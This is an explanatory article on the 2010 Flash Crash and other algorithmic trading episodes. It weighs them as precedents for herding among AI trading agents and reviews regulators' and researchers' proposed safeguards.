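# The 2010 Flash Crash and other algorithmic trading episodes as a precedent for herding among AI agents

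## What happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010?

The Flash Crash was a collapse and recovery of US share prices that took about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in a market where automated trading programs placed most of the orders. Writers on artificial intelligence cite it as a case of many programs interacting to produce an outcome that none of their owners wanted. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) cite a study of the crash in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, when they warn that errors tolerable in one system could compound across a network of them. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden has warned that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*), and Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee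 has given a similar warning (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

No AI agents traded in 2010. The trading programs used then were simpler and sent orders according to fixed rules or statistical models. An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that takes actions, such as placing trades, without a person approving each step.

### The market and its terms

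The crash began in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose buyer gains when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rises and loses when it falls. Traders settle in cash, so no shares change hands. Each contract represents $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that day. A fund that owns shares can hedge by selling E-minis, because gains on the contracts offset some of its losses on the shares when the market drops. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the exchange's record of every regular E-mini trade over four days. They note that the E-mini attracted more dollar volume than any other US share-index product, and that earlier research found it did the most to set the price of the market as a whole.

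The E-mini trades on an electronic platform run by CME, the Chicago exchange company. The platform keeps an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A market order trades at the best prices available in the book, so a large one can use up the best offers and then trade at worse prices. Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, and it is higher when the book holds many offers near the current price. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell. Some market makers on the stock exchanges had a duty to keep quoting, but nobody in the E-mini market had one.

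A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and keep them small. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, put such firms' share of trading in US equities at more than half. An execution algorithm splits one large order into many small ones according to a rule. Gensler (2010) told a Senate subcommittee that an investor picks the settings from a drop-down menu, including the share of total volume that the orders may make up, then clicks "OK" and leaves the rest to the program. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast.

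Many sellers can act at once for different reasons, and the results look similar on a price chart. Herding means doing what others do because they are doing it, even against one's own information. For example, a trader who has good reason to think a share is underpriced sells it anyway because everyone else seems to be selling. In a common response, many agents act alike because they share a signal or a design, without copying one another, as when a hundred programs sell in the same second on the same bad inflation figure. A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes its own input, so one change can cause more. Stop-loss orders, which become market orders to sell once the price falls to a set level, can form a loop in which each sale lowers the price and triggers the next order.

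### The fall in the futures market

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, reconstructed the day's events. They released preliminary findings on 18 May and their main report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. All times below are Eastern.

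Investors were nervous from the morning on. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes them moving to safer assets on news of the European debt crisis and paying more to insure against a Greek default. By 2:30 p.m. the S&P 500 was down 3%, and the E-mini's order book had been thinning all day, according to the SEC's Gregg Berman (2011, in *Market Structure*).

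At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm that targeted 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The press named the company as Waddell & Reed, according to the economist Donald Marron (Marron (2010), *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*).

In the previous twelve months, the E-mini had seen only two single-day sell programs as large or larger, one of them by the same company. In that earlier program, the company combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the whole sale took about twenty minutes. The difference suggests that the choice of rule mattered a good deal, though this is not a clean test of the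 two methods because the market was already under strain on 6 May.

High-frequency traders and other short-term firms bought the first contracts, as did some longer-term investors and arbitrageurs. Arbitrageurs profit from price gaps between nearly identical assets. In this case, they bought the falling E-mini and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index. These trades spread the selling pressure from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

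The short-term firms soon held as many contracts as they wanted. High-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of them aggressively, competing with the algorithm for the same buyers. Over the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all volume, so almost all of their trading cancelled out. The staff called this a "hot potato" effect, in which fast firms bought contracts and resold them to one another within moments, though researchers have since disputed how far it made the fall worse. Kirilenko and colleagues found that all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net on any of the four days, less than a tenth of what the fund company had to sell. Longer-term buyers had to take the rest, and they were not arriving fast enough.

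The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m., then fell faster. By 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remained in the book, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day. A CME safeguard called Stop Logic then halted trading for five seconds. It is triggered when executing the next stop-loss orders would move the price by more than six index points. During the halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders can execute, and an auction then sets a new starting price. Stop Logic had also been triggered several times in the autumn of 2008. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m., prices steadied, and the E-mini began to rise.

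The algorithm kept selling after the pause, when buyers had returned and the price was rising. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. and sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51. It averaged about 2,700 contracts a minute during the fall and more than 6,000 a minute during the recovery, so heavy automatic selling cannot be the whole explanation for the crash.

### The volume loop

The algorithm sold faster as trading volume rose, and its own sales added to that volume. Marron called this positive feedback and blamed it for the crash. A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect could be.

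Suppose everyone else trades a constant 50,000 contracts a minute, and short-term firms resell each of the algorithm's contracts four times within the same minute. Each contract the algorithm sells then adds five to that minute's volume, one for the sale and four for the resales. The algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume.

| Minute | Algorithm's sales | Resales | Others' trades | Total volume |
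|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 4,500 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 72,500 |
| 2 | 6,525 | 26,100 | 50,000 | 82,625 |
| 3 | 7,436 | 29,745 | 50,000 | 87,181 |
| Eventually | 8,182 | 32,727 | 50,000 | 90,909 |

If the algorithm sells *s* contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (50,000 + 5*s*) in the next, or 4,500 + 0.45*s*. Each extra contract leads to less than half a contract in the next minute, so sales settle near 8,180 a minute, nearly double the 4,500 it would sell without this feedback. For sales to grow without limit, each contract would have to lead to at least one more in the following minute. Under a 9% rule, that would take about ten resales per contract (0.09 × 11.1 = 1).

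The invented volumes are plausible. If 140,000 contracts were a third of the trading between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the real market was handling more than 100,000 a minute. But the example leaves out prices and assumes that somebody buys every contract. The second assumption failed on 6 May. The loop sped up the selling, and the withdrawal of buyers turned it into a collapse. At 8,180 contracts a minute, a seller uses up buy orders for 1,050 contracts in under eight seconds. That morning's buy orders would have lasted about thirteen minutes at the same rate, even if nobody had placed a new one.

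### The collapse in individual shares

The staff described two liquidity crises, one in the E-mini and another in individual shares, which was at its worst after the futures market had begun to recover. About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price, but some of the others had practically no buyers for a few minutes.

Berman explained that market makers' software had stopped trading automatically, as it was built to do when a risk limit was breached or when prices moved so fast that the data might be wrong. Firms had reason to doubt the data, because public reports of trades in many New York-listed shares were running late. Some firms did not want to trade in such a market even if the prices were real. Some that returned quoted a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. Many market makers in exchange-traded funds withdrew entirely, because a fund's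 value depends on the shares it holds, and it is very hard to work out what to bid when the prices of many of those shares are moving sharply.

Sell orders kept coming, many of them stop-loss orders from small investors. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 levels. About 70% of those securities were exchange-traded funds. Schapiro testified that shares of two of the ten largest companies by market value fell 36.7% and 19.5% before recovering nearly all of their losses.

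Some shares traded at a penny because of stub quotes, which the SEC (2010) defined as quotes so far from the market that nobody intends them to execute. A market maker that had to post both a buying and a selling price, but did not want to trade, could meet this duty by offering to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000. Once the genuine quotes had gone, the stub quotes were the best prices left in the book, and market orders traded against them. The SEC approved rules against the practice in November 2010.

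By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too. The exchanges then cancelled trades made more than 60% away from the earlier price. They chose that threshold after the event, and the SEC (2010) acknowledged that the process was not transparent to traders. An investor who had sold at 55% below the earlier price therefore had to bear the loss. The drop did not trigger the market-wide circuit breakers, and no pause for individual shares yet applied across the exchanges.

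### The staff's lessons

In May the staff had found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism. In *Crash Cart*, a response to the September report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". The staff's own lessons fit that conclusion. They wrote that in a market under stress, automated execution of one large order can set off extreme price moves, especially when the algorithm ignores price, and that the interaction of such algorithms with other trading programs can quickly erode liquidity. They also drew attention to the firms' own trading pauses. Each pause may be prudent for the firm that uses it, but when many firms stop together the market loses its buyers. Uncertainty about which trades the exchanges would cancel gave firms another reason to stay out. The staff preferred a pause that covers a whole market, as CME's did, because it gives everyone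 time to reassess.

The CFTC and SEC staff also warned in their report that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, especially when prices are volatile. CME Group (2010) responded that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading and less than 9% of trading during the sale. Both figures may be right, but they do not show that the sale was small, because much of the volume in those minutes was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The 6,000 contracts that the short-term firms were together prepared to hold are a better measure of what the market could absorb quickly, and the order was more than twelve times that.

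## Did the trading programs herd, in 2010 and in other episodes?

High-frequency traders sold into a falling market during the 2010 crash and probably made the fall worse, but they traded much as they had on the days before, and the trade records do not show them copying one another. In a June 2010 survey, US retail financial advisers assigned more blame, with more than 80% naming overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as a main cause of the crash, according to the 2010 draft of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues.

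### What the trading accounts show

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 E-mini accounts by their trading pattern from 3 to 6 May. They looked for intermediaries, which buy and sell all day without building up a large position. An account qualified if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, ended those days with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its trading volume, and strayed little from that position during the day. They labelled the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, market makers. A high-frequency trader traded about thirty times as often as a market maker.

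The classification of firms as intermediaries did not depend on their behaviour on 6 May. If it had, a firm that panicked and built up a large position that day would have been left out of its group, and the group would have looked steadier than it was.

The main test relates each group's buying and selling to price changes, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + Σ β(i)Δp(t−i) + ε(t), for i from 0 to 20

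*y* is the number of contracts the group holds, and *p* is the price in ticks, the smallest possible price steps. Each β(i) is the number of contracts the group tends to buy for a one-tick rise *i* seconds earlier. The terms in φ and δ account for the group's own recent trading and its tendency to return to a small position, α is a constant, and ε is the unexplained remainder. In the 2010 draft, when the price rose one tick on the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy about 32 contracts in the same second and market makers tended to sell about 14.

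Kirilenko and colleagues then checked whether these relationships changed while prices fell on 6 May. For high-frequency traders, only the price coefficient for four seconds earlier changed detectably. The market makers' pattern clearly changed. They also held the contracts they had bought until after the five-second pause, and according to the 2010 draft, about half of them then closed their positions and left the market. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change among the high-frequency traders, though it would have been less likely to miss a sudden switch to copying.

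The timing of these firms' trades suggests that they were not simply following other traders, even though they consistently bought as prices rose and sold as they fell. On the ordinary days, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of aggressive buying, meaning purchases that trade at once against a standing offer. Their share was 58% among the last 100 contracts before the price moved up and 15% among the first 100 afterwards. The pattern on 6 May was similar. Kirilenko and colleagues think it fits "stale quote sniping", in which a fast firm takes offers that slower traders have not yet updated. Firms that race to use the same signal are making a common response. But the data left out orders that never traded, so the study could not establish whether the firms were reacting to other traders' orders or to their own information.

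Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the 2010 crash but did exacerbate it. The selling pressure came from longer-term investors, who sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought while prices fell. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts net and market makers never more than 1,500, so they could not have absorbed the difference without abandoning their usual strategies. But when the high-frequency traders sold some 2,000 contracts, they used up buyers that the fund company needed. A sale of that size would hardly have mattered on an ordinary afternoon, but on 6 May it was nearly twice the number of contracts on the buy side of the order book when the price reached its low.

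The "hot potato" trading peaked just before the pause. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m., the 16 accounts traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, while their combined position changed by only about 200. The draft attributes this to the loss of their usual trading partners, which left them to trade with one another. In the 2017 version, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the sale of 2,000 contracts "coincided with significant additional price declines". The regressions can't show whether the sale caused the declines, because prices and holdings influence each other.

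### Spoofing and broken arbitrage

In 2015 US authorities named another possible contributor, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home. They accused him of spoofing, which means giving a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted to a fraudulent scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014 and earned him at least $12.9 million. One of his programs typically placed five sell orders a little above the market price and moved them within half a second whenever the price changed, so they were unlikely to trade. He switched it on about 14 times on 6 May 2010, and while it was active his orders averaged more than 20% of the sell side of the order book.

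Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that the trader had pleaded guilty to charges that he contributed to the crash. But the plea agreement's statement of facts describes his orders on the day of the crash without attributing the crash to them, and the one count of spoofing concerns a day in March 2014.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, doubted that Sarao's orders mattered much. They used the exchange's complete order-book data, timed to the millisecond, whereas earlier studies had relied mostly on completed trades. Sell orders did build up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market, and they found little or no relationship between such distant orders and later price moves. Government experts had argued the opposite. Aldrich and colleagues judged it "highly unlikely" that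 Sarao caused the crash and found the data consistent with the SEC and CFTC staff's account. They could not rule out that some programs looked for imbalances among orders far from the market price. Such programs would have sold because other traders seemed eager to sell, which would be the closest thing to herding in the episode.

They also found that public reports of trades in the SPY fund began to run late at about the time the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. If firms withdrew because of the stale prices and came back when the label showed that the prices were late, part of the crash was a shared response to bad data. The researchers called this preliminary, since the rush of trading may itself have caused the delay.

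In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that arbitrage between markets broke down, leaving the fund company to depend on buyers in a single market. Their account in INSEAD Knowledge adds that prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks whose links broke first also crashed first. They call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, part of the damage came from programs that stopped trading, which is hard to call herding.

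### August 2007: similar portfolios

Three years earlier, in the week of 6 August 2007, a group of hedge funds had suffered heavy losses together for a different reason. These funds used statistical models to buy some shares and sell others short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The two sides were of equal value, so the effects of a general rise or fall in the market should have roughly cancelled out. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds lost 5% to 30% that month.

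The funds do not publish their holdings, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to the gap. The middle column below assumes that the fund held $2 of long and short positions for every $1 of capital. The right-hand column assumes that it borrowed heavily to hold $8, so the returns there are four times as large, apart from rounding.

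| Date in August 2007 | Simulated return at 2:1 | Simulated return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The S&P 500 rose on the Tuesday and the Wednesday, so a general fall in share prices cannot explain the first losses. Khandani and Lo proposed the "unwind hypothesis", that one or more large funds of this type had to close their positions quickly, perhaps to meet demands for cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. In their account, this pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the shares they had sold short. Those funds then lost money, breached their own or their lenders' risk limits, and cut their positions too, which moved prices further. The rebound on Friday fits this hypothesis, because prices tend to recover after a forced sale,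 whereas bad news about the companies would have left them low.

The funds held similar positions because they had used similar methods. Their models used the same historical data and so found the same patterns to bet on, and many managers used the same few commercial risk models. Competition had also made the bets less profitable. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, before trading costs, and by 2007 a fund needed leverage of almost 9:1 to match the return of 1998. The simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress during the financial crisis of August 1998.

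Khandani and Lo warned that their evidence was indirect and that they might be "far off the mark". Khandani and Lo (2011) returned to the episode with transaction data in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* and placed its start earlier. Their simulations pointed to a brief unwind on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August, followed from 8 August by a temporary withdrawal of market-making capital. The later losses therefore resembled the Flash Crash in that the firms that usually take the other side of trades withdrew.

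### A false tweet and an unexplained rally

In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false alert about explosions at the White House. INSEAD Knowledge lists the market's reaction among the decade's flash crashes. The common element here was a signal, the false alert. Programs that scan the same news feed for alarming words can all sell within moments of such a message, even if their owners have no contact with each other. Some traders may have sold only because they saw the price dropping, so the episode could also have included some imitation.

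On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury bond, which falls when the bond's price rises, moved within a range of 37 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, and each of those followed a major policy announcement. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. the yield dropped 16 basis points and came back, with no news to explain it. Staff of five agencies investigated and reported their findings in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015).

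The staff found no single cause. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30 a.m., but the surprise was modest and the sharpest move came an hour later. Some investors had been closing out bets on higher interest rates, which may have pushed yields down over the day, but net positions changed little during the twelve minutes. The staff also could not tie the swing to any large order like the one in 2010.

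The staff could document that market depth, the volume of standing offers, fell dramatically in the hour before the swing. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale. High-speed trading firms kept the gap narrow but offered smaller quantities. These firms also initiated most of the buying as prices rose and most of the selling as they fell, while continuing to post offers for others to trade against. The staff inferred that the firms were using more than one kind of strategy. That makes it unlikely that a single shared design drove the whole swing, even though the ten most active firms did over 90% of the group's trading in the bonds themselves.

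### Programs that act alike without causing trouble

These episodes became known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often similar programs trade side by side without harm. That requires data from ordinary days. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) uses such data from EBS, an electronic platform where banks trade currencies with one another. The data cover trading between the euro, the dollar and the yen, minute by minute, from 2003 to the end of 2007, and show whether a person or a computer placed each order. EBS began to admit trading programs in 2003. By the end of 2007, they took part in nearly 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading by volume, and in about 80% of euro-yen trading.

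Chaboud and colleagues could not see the programs' strategies, so they inferred how alike the strategies were from how often computers traded with each other. As an invented example, suppose that computers post half of all offers and initiate half of all trades. If partners met at random, a quarter of trading would be between two computers. If the observed share were only 15%, the likely reason would be that computers tended to want the same side of the market at the same time, since two buyers cannot trade with each other. The real data showed such a shortfall, which suggests that the programs' strategies were highly correlated. In an earlier version of the study, they concluded that computers' strategies were less diverse than those of human traders.

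Yet the correlation did no visible harm on average. The earlier version found no clear evidence that program trading raised volatility, and if anything it slightly lowered it. The later version found that program trading reduced two signs of mispricing: chances to make a riskless profit by trading the three currencies in a circle, and predictable patterns in very short-term price moves. More closely correlated strategies were associated with fewer of these chances for riskless profit but had no significant association with the predictable patterns.

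This is the best evidence that programs can act alike without destabilising a market, and the arbitrage result suggests why. Many programs trading against the same mispricing together correct the price, whereas programs that all have to sell the same asset at once push its price away from its value.

The same data contain an example of the harmful kind. On 16 August 2007, a week after the hedge funds' losses, the yen rose sharply against the dollar at about 6 a.m. and again at noon, New York time. Both times, computers as a group were selling dollars aggressively, mostly to people, while the orders that people initiated were split almost evenly between buying and selling. Observers attributed the moves to hedge funds and banks closing the "carry trade", in which they borrow yen at low interest rates to invest in currencies that pay more. In the afternoon people began to buy dollars and partly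 reversed the move. The yen had jumped in the same way several times since the late 1990s, so this kind of rush can happen without programs. The finding of no harm is an average over a little more than four years, which can hide short harmful episodes like this one.

### Sorting the episodes

The Flash Crash was a case of feedback among programs that followed different rules. The fund company's algorithm, the high-frequency traders, the arbitrageurs and the market makers in individual shares each changed the conditions that the others faced. The Treasury swing of 2014 may also have been a case of feedback, but that is partly a guess because its trigger is unknown. After the false tweet, programs reacted in the same way to the same signal. In August 2007, both the hedge funds and the currency traders were exposed because they already held similar positions, so a forced sale by one could hurt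 the rest.

None of these episodes clearly shows herding in the strict sense. The fund company's algorithm in 2010 set its pace by how much others traded, but ignored whether they were buying or selling. The hedge funds of 2007 acted against their own information by selling shares that still ranked well in their models, but losses and lenders' limits explain those sales without imitation. Anyone who sold because of the tweet was acting on news, even though it was false.

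Some herding may still have occurred. Trade records show what a firm did and when, but to detect herding, a researcher also has to know what the firm would have done if it had not seen the others act. That is very hard to find out without an experiment.

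## What do the Cooperative AI Foundation and financial regulators take from the Flash Crash?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems cooperate, published a report in February 2025 that uses the Flash Crash as an example of a feedback loop among automated agents. A footnote suggests that such problems could get worse if a few AI models make the decisions for a vast number of agents. The trading records fit the report's description of a feedback loop. The footnote's prediction may also be right, but it needs other evidence because the trading programs in 2010 were not very similar.

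### How the report uses the crash

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into three types: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. They also list seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these: unequal information, network effects, the selection pressures that shape agents, destabilising dynamics, a lack of trust or of credible commitments, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has), and security threats that arise among many agents. The report has 44 authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

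Hammond and colleagues discuss the crash most fully under destabilising dynamics, their heading for systems that change in response to one another. They write that trading algorithms "entered into an unexpected feedback loop". Feedback loops can also lead to wars and ecological disasters, but flash crashes are unusually fast. Competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, who then have little time to react when something goes wrong.

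Speed was only part of the problem in 2010. Nobody could have intervened in the last seconds before futures trading paused, but a person watching the fund company's order had time to stop it earlier. The algorithm ran for about twenty minutes, and the steepest fall began nine minutes in.

The report discusses "homogeneity and correlated failures" separately, under network effects. Agents are homogeneous when many of them are built on the same or similar models. Few organisations can afford to build a state-of-the-art model, so Hammond and colleagues think it likely that a small number of similar models will power many agents. Those agents would share weaknesses and biases, and overlapping training data could make them even more alike. This passage does not mention the Flash Crash, but earlier in the chapter flash crashes are listed as network failures, along with blackouts and ecosystem collapse.

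According to footnote 39 to the case study of the crash, agents with similar strategies and highly correlated signals can create instability by all buying or selling at once. The problem might become much worse if only a handful of frontier models, the most capable ones available, made the decisions for many agents that merely seem diverse.

### Checking the case study

The case study puts the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. SEC and CFTC staff reported in September 2010 that the main share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes. US shares were worth roughly $15 trillion at the time, so the sudden drop comes to between $750 billion and $900 billion. One trillion is a little high but fair as a round number. Most of the loss was on paper and lasted less than half an hour.

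The case study also reports that trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before, and attributes the increase to the presence of high-frequency trading algorithms. That explanation is too strong, since the same kind of firm had been trading the day before. High-frequency traders accounted for about a third of E-mini volume in the minutes of the steepest fall. If their share was similar in whatever market the eightfold figure describes, volume without them would still have been more than five times the previous day's level.

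The case study's account of what caused the crash matches the 2017 paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, who found that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. However, it leaves out the fund company's execution algorithm, whose volume rule created the clearest feedback loop that day.

### Does the crash show the danger of sameness?

Footnote 39 is brief. With the passage on homogeneity filling the gaps, the argument runs as follows:

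1. Frontier models are expensive to build, so a handful of them end up behind a vast number of agents.
2. Agents built on the same or similar models tend to choose the same action when they receive the same information.
3. Many of them receive the same information at about the same time, so they act together.
4. Their combined action changes something they all watch, such as a price, and the change prompts the next round of action.

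The first step depends on a trend, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that new developers have recently produced cheaper models of state-of-the-art quality. The second step is a claim about behaviour that only experiments can settle. Two agents running on the same model can have different instructions, data and holdings, so a pension fund's agent may buy on the same news that leads a day trader's agent to sell.

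If the second step holds even weakly, the third matters a lot. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell one contract, with even odds. When they choose independently, most orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance (the standard deviation) is √1,000, or about 32 contracts. If any two agents' choices have correlation *ρ*, the typical imbalance is √(1,000 × (1 + 999*ρ*)). At *ρ* = 0.1 that is about 318 contracts, ten times as many, and if all the agents always agree it is 1,000.

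The fourth step depends on the setting. The correlated currency trading programs of 2003 to 2007 did no visible harm on average, but acting alike is more dangerous when each action strengthens the signal that prompted it, as with stop-loss orders.

The Flash Crash is good evidence for the fourth step but poor evidence for the second and third, because the programs involved had different designs and aims. The fund company's algorithm was set to complete a large order regardless of price, the high-frequency traders wanted to hold very little, and the arbitrageurs sought to profit from the gap between futures and share prices. The case therefore shows feedback among different agents, in a market that crashed despite its good mix of designs.

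Hammond and colleagues could reasonably reply that they describe their risk factors as "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive" and expect one factor to start a failure that another makes worse. The footnote also describes only what can happen if agents share signals and strategies, without claiming that the programs of 2010 did. On this reading, shared signals and strategies would strengthen a feedback loop that can exist without them.

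The events of 2010 support that reply in one respect. Many market makers in individual shares had automatic trading pauses that took effect at about the same time, because the firms had similar safety rules and responded to a shared signal. However, the firms withdrew together rather than selling together. The hedge fund losses of August 2007 are a much closer precedent for losses caused by similar strategies.

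### Warnings from regulators and legislators

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with outside agents, also cites the crash, and notes that language models did not drive the trading. In its main example, a seller cuts a price slightly, a large population of shopping agents switches to that seller at once, and they all then respond to the seller's reaction. According to the framework, flash crashes and bank runs are well known, but the possibility of equally fast feedback loops outside high-frequency trading is new.

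Financial regulators have mostly worried about agents that respond alike. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their objectives drift. She did not mention 2010, but she asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called for an AI kill switch in September, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

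Breeden also described experiments with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank of England had told Parliament in April about its tests, while rejecting a committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

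Her colleague Jonathan Hall has raised the subject since at least May 2024, when he gave a speech about "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous systems that their own traders may not fully understand. He said that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* In October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at present, but that herding was among the potential risks, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity, Jakubowski reported. Of these, the threat to liquidity is closest to what happened in 2010.

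Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, in the Bank's assessment, agents could speed up movements of deposits as well as investments, and could do harm even if each one works as intended. The Bank still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. In a survey published with the Financial Conduct Authority in October, 46% of the financial firms that answered in full reported using agents that can act within defined restrictions, while only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

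The same Financial Stability Report also describes hedge funds using borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in many government bond markets. Market participants told the Bank that funds cutting such positions contributed to a rise in French bond yields. This pattern resembles August 2007 and can occur without AI agents.

Tobias Adrian, the departing chief financial economist of the International Monetary Fund, connected AI to both herding and flash crashes in a July 2026 essay. *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026), a German news summary, reports that he linked the danger to concentration.

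In the United States, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats wrote to the SEC on 23 June about brokers that had begun to let small investors connect outside AI agents to their accounts. The brokers state in their disclaimers that they do not supervise or audit these agents. The lawmakers warn that agents trained on similar data could make correlated trades. They asked thirteen questions, including whether the SEC has evaluated this risk and who is liable when an agent causes a loss, and wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a blog post, found no public reply as of 13 August.

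The letter calls correlated trading "herding", but it describes agents that respond in the same way without needing to observe one another. This affects the choice of remedy, because hiding agents' trades from one another would reduce copying but would not stop agents from reaching the same decision separately.

### The proposed remedies

Hammond and colleagues propose addressing homogeneity by using a wider range of models, monitoring agents for correlated behaviour and introducing new models and updates gradually. They suggest that regulators could address unstable dynamics by requiring a pause, or a return to earlier strategies, when a system's behaviour crosses some threshold. For the most important systems, regulators might also control whether models update together or at different times, limit the size and frequency of updates, or cap the number of agents that interact.

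Each of these measures has a drawback or a gap. A wider range of models would reduce common responses, but variety did not prevent the 2010 crash. Returning to an earlier strategy helps only if that strategy suits the new conditions, and thousands of agents returning at once would again be changing course together. Staggering updates would contain the damage from a faulty one but delay security patches, which Breeden wants installed quickly because attackers can study a released patch to find the hole it closes. She also cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 as a case where patching itself caused disruption.

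Monitoring for correlated behaviour requires somebody who can see many firms' agents at once. Even with exchange records to work from, the SEC and CFTC staff took almost five months to publish their main account of one afternoon. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a US research institute, took up this problem at a workshop in Paris in 2026, which Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* puts at 40 experts. The resulting memo, as outlined in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, has five areas for action:

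- **Identify:** standard IDs for agents and registries of models, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is accountable.
- **Evaluate:** tests of how agents behave when they interact with other systems.
- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring, with automated containment that works as fast as the agents do.
- **Report:** ways to report incidents before they spread.
- **Incentivise:** liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward careful behaviour.

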